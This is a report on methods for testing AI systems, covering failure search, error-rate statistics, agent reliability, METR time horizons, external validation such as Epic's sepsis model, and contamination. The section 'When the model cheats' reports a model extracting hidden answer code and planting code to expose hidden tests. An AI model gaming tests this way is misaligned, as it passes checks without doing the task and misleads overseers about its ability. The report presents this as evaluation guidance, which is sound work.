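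This approach requires someone to build a realistic, adjustable description of the input, and for the car it also requires simulated drives on the candidate roads. The description limits what the search can find. Riccio and Tonella's roads were flat, had two lanes of fixed width and were always in clear weather, so the search could find problems with bends but not with fog. DLFuzz, a tool that changes individual pixels instead of using such a description, produced failures that were less realistic and more alike.

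Text has no points to drag, but a tester can still make pairs by changing one phrase at a time.

### Questions written by another model

A language model can also write the test questions and use the answers to choose what to ask next. In Wang and Lu (2026), *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, GLM-4-9B questions smaller models to find the limits of their knowledge. After each answer, a program calculates the entropy of the smaller model's word choices, E = −Σ P(*w*) log P(*w*), where P(*w*) is the probability the model gives to word *w*. Entropy is low when the model gives one word most of the probability and high when it spreads the probability over many words.

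The reward for a question is |E_previous − E_current|, the size of the change in entropy since the last answer. Wang and Lu reason that uncertainty changes sharply near the edge of a model's knowledge. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses these rewards to learn which questions to choose, and occasionally picks one at random to explore new areas. Each run ends when entropy falls below a threshold or the questions run out.

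The distribution of entropy across more than 2,000 answers had two peaks. Wang and Lu count a question as within the model's knowledge if the entropy is 40 or less and beyond it if the entropy is 170 or more. Only about 20% of questions fell in between. Averaged over 1,000 runs of 50 rounds each, the method reached the low-entropy region, though more slowly than human experts did, while random questions from a science book never reached it. A search of that size could take up to 50,000 questions. That is practical for the six- and seven-billion-parameter models in the study, but less so for a large commercial model.

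The method's weakness is that it classifies new questions by entropy alone, and nobody checks whether the answers are right. It classifies "Are there limits to human creativity?" as beyond the model's knowledge, with an entropy of 211, but the question simply has many reasonable answers. It classifies "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" as within the model's knowledge, even though there were several such wars and different treaties ended them. Answer length probably distorts the figures too. A single choice among 65,000 words has an entropy of at most 16 bits, so values around 200 must be totals over many words, and longer answers will tend to score higher.

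On one set of questions that people had already labelled, entropy correctly flagged 78.2% of the unanswerable ones but scored only 61.4% on the answerable ones. It did better overall than the other measures, but it makes enough errors that people still need to review the results. The search is also limited to questions that the questioning model can generate. GLM-4-9B comes from the same developer as two of the three models it tested, so it may share some of their blind spots.

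### Finding the flood slice

The insurer in the hypothetical example can start by grouping the 25 errors from its test of 2,000 claims. Six of them are among the 100 flood claims. If the true error rate on floods were 2%, the chance of six or more errors would be about 1.5%, so a test like EvalTree's would flag the slice. But the insurer probably looked at other slices too. If it checked 20 slices of 100 claims, each with a true error rate of 2%, the chance that at least one would have six or more errors is about 27%.

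So the flood result is a lead, and the insurer should check it on a new random sample of past flood claims. Handlers could review 300 claims in 100 hours, at 20 minutes each. The insurer would expect them to find about 18 errors if the error rate is 6%, but only 6 if it is 2%.

Meanwhile a tester can find out what is going wrong. Suppose that in four of the six errors, water came up through a drain and the assistant refused the claim as a plumbing fault. The tester writes pairs of claims that differ only in whether the water rose "through the drain" or "through the floor". If handlers would pay both but the assistant keeps refusing the drain version, she has found a specific failure. She can then use a language model to write a hundred more drain claims in different words, and ask a handler to discard any that no customer would send. None of these invented claims should count towards the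 error rate.

If the original test had contained no flood claims, grouping the errors would not have revealed the problem with them. A list of required behaviours taken from the policy would have shown that flood claims were missing from the test, because the policy names flooding as a cause it covers.

### When to stop

As with unknown driving scenarios, testers should track how often they find new kinds of failure. A hundred refused drain claims count as one kind. When a method stops turning up new kinds, the tester should try a different method before concluding that few remain.

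Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many kinds of failure they have missed, using a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 12 kinds of failure in the claims assistant and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's kinds, so perhaps it found half of all the kinds there are, which would make 20. Together the teams have found 16, leaving about four. This assumes that every kind is equally easy to find and that the teams' searches are independent. In practice both teams will tend to find the obvious failures, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If both rely on the same language model for ideas, the estimate will be lower still.

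The insurer could decide in advance to stop after three batches of 100 claims, with each batch produced by a different method, have revealed no new kind of failure serious enough to risk exceeding its tolerance. It should stop sooner if it finds a failure that rules out release, because fixing that failure may change which other cases fail. If it stops only because the budget has run out, it should record that, so that nobody later takes a short list of known failures as evidence that there are few.

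## Measuring how often it fails and how difficulty changes the rate

To find out whether the insurance assistant meets its tolerance, a tester has to decide how many claims to sample at random. The number is easiest to work out for a test with no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three. A 2% tolerance requires about 150 clean trials, and the insurer's tolerance for data releases, 1 in 100,000, would require about 300,000.

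Even a system with a true failure rate of 1%, half the tolerance, has only a 22% chance of completing 150 trials without a failure. The tester can instead plan a longer test, with about 240 trials if she allows one failure or 315 if she allows two. She has to choose the plan in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if she keeps adding trials until the result looks good.

When there are failures, she can calculate an interval for the true rate. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well when failures are rare, puts the assistant's overall error rate (25 in 2,000) between 0.8% and 1.8%, which is below the tolerance. For floods, 6 errors in 100 give an interval of 2.8% to 12.5%, all of it above the tolerance. But the insurer chose to look at floods because of their errors, so it should rely on the fresh sample of 300 flood claims. If 18 of those are wrong, the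 interval narrows to between 3.8% and 9.3%. With an error rate of 1% on ordinary claims, the overall rate would then reach 2% when floods make up between 12% and 36% of claims, which supports the insurer's 10% cap.

All of this assumes independent trials. If the tester runs ten claims fifteen times each, she has 150 results but learns about only ten claims. With *m* runs per claim and a correlation of ρ between results on the same claim, *n* trials give about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, her 150 trials are equivalent to about 19 independent ones.

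### The test's own questions and the wider set

A test score can describe how well a model does on the questions in the test, or how well it would do on the wider set of questions they represent. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3).

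Suppose a model always gets 80 of a test's 100 questions right and always gets the other 20 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, because running the test again would change nothing. Its generalized accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%, since another 100 questions of the same kind might be easier or harder for it. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who picks the model with the higher score may be choosing it only because the test's questions happened to suit it.

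Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the chance *p* that a language model answers a question correctly follows

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*,

where *a* is the language model's ability and *d* the question's difficulty. The method treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve and estimates how wide the curve is. Generalized accuracy is the average success rate over the whole curve, including levels of difficulty that happen to be missing from the test.

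This method gave narrower intervals than simple averaging on data from 22 language models and three benchmarks. It needs extra assumptions, which can be wrong, though it offers some ways to check them. It also doesn't extend the result to other kinds of questions.

### Running the same task again

A model that solves a task 90% of the time will solve it eight times running in only 43% of attempts, if its runs are independent. Eight clean runs are also weak evidence, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. (The rule of three gives 37%, as it is inaccurate for such small numbers.)

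Agents fail every time on some tasks and only some of the time on others. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, runs each agent six times on each task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% in every run, it would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2% of these tasks.

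The same split appears within ordinary benchmarks. NIST compared two tasks on which a set of language models averaged roughly 83%. One consisted of word problems about simple tables, and the other involved judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered any given table question more consistently than any given logic question, but their success varied more from one table question to the next.

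In January 2026, NIST released draft guidance on automated testing, AI 800-2, for comment with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show whether a failure is consistent or random.

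Whether to use more questions or repeat the same ones depends on what the tester wants to know. With *n* questions and *k* runs of each, the variance of the average score is (*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*, where *B* is the variance between questions and *W* is the variance between runs of the same question. Repeats reduce only the *W* term. Suppose a model averages 80%, *B* is 0.10, *W* is 0.06, and the tester can make 1,000 runs. One run on each of 1,000 questions gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, while five runs on each of 200 questions give 2.4. New questions are therefore better for estimating the average failure rate, if the tester can get them. To learn whether the system fails on particular cases or at random, she has to run the same questions more than once.

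### A reliability study of fifteen models

The Princeton comment draws on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the most thorough attempt so far to measure how agents vary as well as how often they succeed. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work found errors in the other 24.

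Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and field names. Afterwards they asked each agent how confident it was, and a language model checked the record for broken rules. Their twelve measures run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Measure | How the score works |
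|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency in kinds of action | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often each kind of action occurs |
| Consistency in order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Resource consistency | exp(−*v*), where *v* is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over cost, time and similar quantities |
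| Robustness to faults, to changed surroundings and to rewording (three measures) | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| Brier score | 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
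| Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Harm | 1 minus the average severity when it did break one (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium, 1 for high) |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It leaves out the last two measures because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would lose very few points in an average.

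Outcome consistency falls sharply when even one run differs from the rest. A task solved in all five runs, or in none, scores 1, but one solved in four of five scores only 0.36. The measure also slightly overstates the consistency of the least consistent agents. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs it will average 0.2, because five results cannot split evenly.

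Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but some still did markedly worse when the same request was reworded. This is a reason for the insurer to test claims in customers' own phrasing as well as in the standard form.

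Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and the newest ones broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Discrimination, which matters for deciding when to abstain, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Harder GAIA tasks made costs less predictable for most models, but did not make the agents consistently more sensitive to faults or rewording.

The study tested 15 models, but its evidence is limited. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of a model's score, and the researchers ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools. They also set the randomness of the models' word choice to zero where they could. They acknowledge that this may overstate reliability in ordinary use, and that the safety results depend on another language model's judgement. The finding of low consistency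 across all 15 models seems secure, but small differences between two models do not.

### Success against task length

Plotting the failure rate against difficulty shows where failures start to increase, which a single rate for easy and hard cases together does not. The tester needs a scale that reflects how difficult each case is for the model, and human labels may be a poor guide to that. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that question-writers assigned and the difficulty for language models.

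METR uses the time a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated rate of success. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times in which they succeed. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

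P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, which gives a β of about 0.58. Someone who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% therefore has to give it tasks less than a tenth as long.

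Few deployers would accept even a 20% failure rate, but extending the curve to 99% success gives a task length that depends almost entirely on the curve's shape. This curve gives *t* = *h*/99^(1/β), or about 7 seconds. A probit curve, another common S-shape, passes through the same two points and gives about 25 seconds. At 90%, the two curves nearly agree, at 7 and 8 minutes. If 2% of the tasks are broken, so that no model can pass them, the model can't succeed 99% of the time at any length.

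METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that broken tasks would affect the result much more.

The curve can be wrong even in the middle of the data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Estimated difficulty was nearly flat across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The logistic curve for Opus 4.5 gives a success rate of 79% on 30-minute tasks and 95% on 2-minute ones. If those tasks are about equally hard for a model, the real rates should be much closer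 together.

The insurer could use the same method, measuring length by the time a handler needs for each claim. Its limit is the length at which the error rate passes 2%. That point is far out on the tail of the curve, so a 50% horizon would give almost no information about it. The insurer should estimate roughly where the limit is and draw most of its further test claims from around that length. Length is only one kind of difficulty, and ability profiles are meant to capture more by rating a task on several demands at once.

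### Where the measurements run out

METR's recent results show that estimates become less certain as models outgrow a test. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 earlier models. The new values generally fell within the old intervals (METR, 2026). The larger set then gave only a rough estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because there are few very long tasks and METR has only guessed how long many of them take humans.

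The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR measured Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at at least 16 hours, but that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. A model that solved all five could still fail on up to 45% of similar tasks. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

In November 2026 METR published an update with harder tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

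METR's time horizons may not carry over to real work. Its standard tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them, and its human times describe someone new to a project rather than an experienced employee. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's measurements of its own internal research work show an 80% horizon that grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. The two sets of tasks differ, so this comparison doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, but it suggests that a deployer with messier work should expect a shorter horizon than the published one.

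### An edge that was partly in the test

A sharp drop in success sometimes comes from the test rather than the model. The best-known dispute over this concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty could be raised one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. It takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small versions but failed almost completely beyond a certain size, even when they were given the solution procedure. As the puzzles neared that size, the models also began to write less reasoning. The Apple team took these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

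Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment written with the help of Claude Opus. Lawsen objected that the models had to list every move, so long solutions exceeded the output limit. When asked for a short program that prints the moves, models did well on 15 disks. Lawsen also pointed out that another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-seat boat, but the Apple team had scored the models as failing on those versions.

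The second objection is decisive for the river puzzle, but the first explains only part of the Hanoi result. The models could write about 64,000 tokens (chunks of text). At roughly ten tokens a move, that is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not 13 (8,191). Yet they were already failing at ten disks (1,023 moves), although their reasoning also used some of the allowance. A later study, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reran both puzzles. Models still had trouble at around eight disks when allowed to solve the Hanoi puzzle in stages, but they solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable ones.

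Even a real drop can look more sudden than it is. If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi wrong just 0.1% of the time, independently, it will complete 77% of eight-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk ones and 2% of twelve-disk ones. The completion rate falls only because puzzles with more disks take more moves.

### Weak prompts and wrong answer keys

A model may also fail because the tester set it up badly. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, or performance optimisation in the NIST draft. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), lists things that can make a model perform below its ability, including unclear instructions, too little reasoning effort, unwanted refusals, and a hosting company that runs a degraded version. It advises testers to read the records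 of failed runs and to compare early results with published ones.

Too much tuning causes the opposite error and makes the score too high. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 200 questions, and every prompt has a true success rate of 90%. If their scores vary independently, the best prompt will score about 94% by luck. The International Network therefore suggests setting aside a few questions for exploration, then using 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It calls tuning on the final questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

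How much effort to put into tuning the prompts and tools depends on the claim the test is meant to support. A developer who wants to know the most a model could do should look for the best prompts and tools. The insurer should test the prompt its assistant will use, since its customers won't benefit from a better one.

Errors in the answer key make even a perfect system appear to fail. If 3% of the answers are wrong, a perfect system will have a measured failure rate of 3% and miss a 2% tolerance. These errors also distort measures of confidence, as the Princeton researchers found on τ-bench, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Evaluators can use estimates of question difficulty, like those in AI 800-3, to find questions worth rechecking.

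The insurer's handlers make mistakes too. If they decided 1% of the 2,000 test claims wrongly, up to 20 of the assistant's 25 apparent errors could be theirs. A second handler should review all 25, along with a random sample of the claims on which the first handler and the assistant agreed, because correcting the disagreements alone can only lower the assistant's measured error rate.

### When the model cheats

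A model can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its usual scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

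The measured time horizon depended on what METR did with those runs. Counting them as failures, its usual practice, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because it left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

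Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures measures how often it does the task within the rules, which is usually what a deployer needs to know. This may still understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed without it. Counting these runs as successes measures only how often the model satisfies the marking program. Discarding them can make the model look better than it is, because it may cheat most often on the tasks it finds hardest.

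Suppose the insurer's test files accidentally include the handler's final decision, and the assistant copies it in 40 of the 2,000 claims. All 40 are scored as correct, but new claims won't include a decision to copy. If the assistant would have got only half of the 40 right on its own, its errors would rise from 25 to 45, a rate of 2.25%, and it would fail. The insurer should remove the decisions from the files, run all 2,000 claims again, and report both the new error rate and how often the assistant copied an answer.

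## Testing on data and tasks unlike the training data

A random sample can give the insurer a precise error rate for the claims it already receives, but it is a poor guide to errors in a new region or on a new kind of damage. To learn how a system performs on unfamiliar cases, a tester has to exclude some kind of case from training or find one that was never included. Developers of narrow predictive models can do this exactly because they have the training data, but people who test language models mostly have to use substitutes. For both kinds of model, the tests below measure whether answers stay correct. Separate tests are needed to check whether a system still behaves safely in new situations.

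### Holding out whole groups

A random split puts scans from the same hospital in both the training and test sets, so it can't reveal that a model has learned to recognise the hospital. A harder test keeps every case from one group, such as a hospital, out of the training data. The choice of group determines which shift in the data the test can detect.

| Held out | What the test probes | In the claims example |
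|---|---|---|
| Random cases | No shift, only performance in familiar conditions | A random tenth of last year's claims |
| Whole people | Reliance on details of particular individuals | Every claim from a tenth of policyholders |
| Devices | Covariate shift in image or sensor quality | All photos from one make of phone |
| Sites or regions | Several shifts at once, in inputs, in how common each answer is, and sometimes in the rules | All claims from coastal counties |
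| Later periods | Drift, including concept shift | All claims since the policy wording changed |
| Nothing, but with a separate score for each group | Subpopulation shift | Flood claims on their own |

A new hospital differs from the old ones in many ways, so the tester can't tell from a drop in accuracy alone which difference caused it. Holding out the data from one scanner at a familiar hospital can narrow down the cause. All these designs need the correct answers for the held-out cases, and estimating performance without them is harder.

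In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues trained models to find tumours in prostate tissue and tested them on patients held out of training. With ordinary stained slides, average accuracy was 90.1% on the training patients and 83.9% on new ones. With infrared images of the same tissue, which carry more chemical information, it fell from 87.6% to 76.4%. Some fall is normal, because models nearly always do better on images they were trained on. Surprisingly, the richer images gave the worse result, which nobody would have noticed from the infrared score alone. The infrared models made almost no use of spatial detail. When the researchers reduced each image to a single average spectrum and retrained the models, test accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

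The number of held-out groups matters as much as the number of cases. Suppose the insurer develops its prompts on claims from some regions, then tests the assistant on 500 claims from each of four others. The assistant makes 5, 7, 6 and 18 errors in those four regions. The overall error rate is 1.8%, and the Wilson interval, which treats all 2,000 claims as independent, runs from 1.3% to 2.5%. But if the insurer wants to estimate the error rate for regions in general, it has only four observations, and an interval based on them runs from about zero to 3.7%. Testing more claims from the same four regions would barely narrow that interval.

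A developer with data from only five hospitals can train five models, each on data from four of the hospitals, and test each one on data from the hospital left out. The results describe the training process. The developer then releases a sixth model, trained on data from all five hospitals, which has not been tested on data from an unfamiliar hospital.

### Ten tests from real shifts

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, adapted ten datasets from medicine, ecology, software and other fields so that researchers could test models on shifts that occur in practice. These are some of the results for models with standard training:

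| Task | Unfamiliar part of the test | Score in the comparison setting | Score under the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Identify animals in photos | New cameras | 47.0 (F1, which penalises both missed and false identifications) | 31.0 |
| Classify land use from satellite images | Later years, in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Find heads of wheat in photos | Fields in new places | 63.3% | 49.6% |
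| Complete computer code | New software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Detect toxic comments | The worst demographic group | 92.2% (average) | 56.0% |

A model may score lower in a new region because the photos there are harder or because they are unfamiliar. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to count anywhere. To separate the two causes, Koh and colleagues trained a second wheat model partly on photos from the new places and tested it on photos from those places. It scored 63.3%, so the 13.7-point gap between the two models comes from unfamiliarity. The hospital comparison has no such control. Its 93.2% comes from slides at the training hospitals, so some of the 22.9-point drop could be because the new hospital's slides are harder. Results at the new hospital also varied considerably between repeated training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

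The rule against tuning on the final questions also applies to held-out groups, so Koh and colleagues chose settings using one set of unseen cameras and computed the final score on another. They also tried three training methods meant to withstand shifts in the data. On most of the datasets these did no better than standard training, although one raised accuracy on the worst group of toxic comments from 56% to 70%.

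WILDS shows that performance can drop sharply on data unlike the training data, but it can't show how common such drops are, because it included only datasets with a large drop. It left out several real shifts that lowered performance only slightly, including one in which a driving model had to recognise objects in new locations.

### A sepsis model at other hospitals

An external validation tests a model at an organisation that had no part in developing it. One of the best-known examples concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, sold a model that scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the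 University of Michigan.

Wong, Otles and colleagues measured the model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.63, substantially less than Epic had reported. At the study's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

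Distribution shift may not explain the whole gap, because Epic and the researchers also used different ground truth. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. The Michigan result also came from only one place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of this first model produced AUROCs from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83.

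A hospital can change over time as much as it differs from other hospitals. Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* names distribution shift as a possible cause but adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt an overstretched hospital.

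Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
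| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis rate among encounters analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but its limits still varied by site. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 could miss many patients whom Michigan's threshold of 14 would catch. A higher AUROC didn't guarantee more useful alerts either. MetroHealth had the highest, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than of Oregon's, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

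This test was less severe than it sounds because every site had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients before using it. The study therefore tested it on later periods at the same hospitals, and Wong, Currey and colleagues say they can't comment on how the model performs without this tuning. They also followed Epic's advice to disregard scores from the first hour when a patient had no blood count yet, which excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. In effect, a blood count within the first hour is one of the model's operating conditions.

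### When the training data are unknown

A deployer can't hold out a group from a commercial language model's training data. The test questions may also be in that data, a problem called contamination. If a model can answer 70% of new questions but has memorised 30% of a test, it will score 0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 70% = 79%. Testers have four ways to deal with this, but none fully replaces a held-out group.

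Testers can use questions written after the model's training data end. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects programming problems with their publication dates. DeepSeek's coding models did markedly worse on problems that one practice site published from September 2023 onwards, which suggests that earlier ones had been in their training data. But the newer problems may also be harder. A tester can check this with a model whose training data end before either set was published. If that model scores 4 points lower on the newer set and the model under test scores 12 points lower, about 8 points of the 12-point drop probably come from having memorized older problems. Testers need new questions for each new model, and a new question can still closely resemble those in the training data.

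Testers can also alter known questions. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 school mathematics questions into templates and varied the names and numbers. Models' scores differed between versions and generally fell when the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant detail lowered scores more, by up to 65%. For example, one question about counting kiwis mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

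*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of change to difficult problems. The original solution method still works after a simple change but fails after a hard one, even though the wording looks much the same. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points on the hard changes. Some of that loss is expected, because the altered problems can require more difficult mathematics. Signs that a model is still applying the original method are better evidence that it has relied on memory. The models tested are well behind current ones, so a tester should reuse the test method rather than the numbers.

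Another approach is to test models on data their developers never see, as NIST does in a programme it started in 2026. Outside organisations supply datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST publishes the scores. The programme opened in July with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests (NIST, 2026). The first three cover quantum dots, genomics and events in video, so for now the programme offers little evidence about language models.

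Keeping test questions secret prevents contamination, but it doesn't make them unfamiliar, since a secret question can closely resemble a public one. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the answers for mistakes, and sending the questions to a commercial model over the internet reveals them to the company that runs it. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

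The fourth option is to train a small model from scratch on known data, as in the experiment with typos. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) does this with puzzles in which a model transforms strings of letters, for example by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The model learns to write out its steps before answering. It did almost perfectly on the combinations of transformations in its training data, but it almost always failed on new combinations of the same transformations. It also failed on strings longer or shorter than those in training. Sometimes it wrote plausible steps and then gave a wrong answer. A little training on the new combinations was enough for the model to solve them, which suggests that it had learned particular patterns rather than a general procedure.

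This is the only one of the four methods that establishes what was missing from training, but such a small model may not represent a large one. A commercial model is trained on far more varied text, so a new combination of familiar operations may be closer to something in its training data. It may also have learned general procedures that a tiny model is too small to learn. The experiment shows that written reasoning can look sound in a system that fails just outside its training data, but it doesn't measure how often any commercial model fails. Repeating it with models of several sizes would help show whether the result applies to large models, particularly if the failure rate fell steadily as the models grew.

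The insurer has an advantage over most testers because its claim files have never been public. It also receives new claims every day, so it can always test on ones filed after the model's training cutoff. It should check that its contract prohibits the model's provider from training on these files.

### A limit that lasted six months

New questions can still belong to a familiar type of task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is designed to make the task itself unfamiliar. It consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The score depends on both the share of games a system completes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

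When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds. The model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context during a long game.

No model tested by March scored above 0.50%. That is still true, but anyone who concluded then that language models can't learn unfamiliar games would have been wrong within six months. Some limits may well be permanent, such as the inability of any model to decrypt the coded message that is too complex for it, but a low score can't show that a limit is permanent. A report of a limit should therefore give the date and the exact version of the model.

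A report should also describe the scaffold. Both September tests used the same model, Astra, so its 62.7% was a limit of one system built around it. A deployer with a different scaffold can't tell from either score what to expect.

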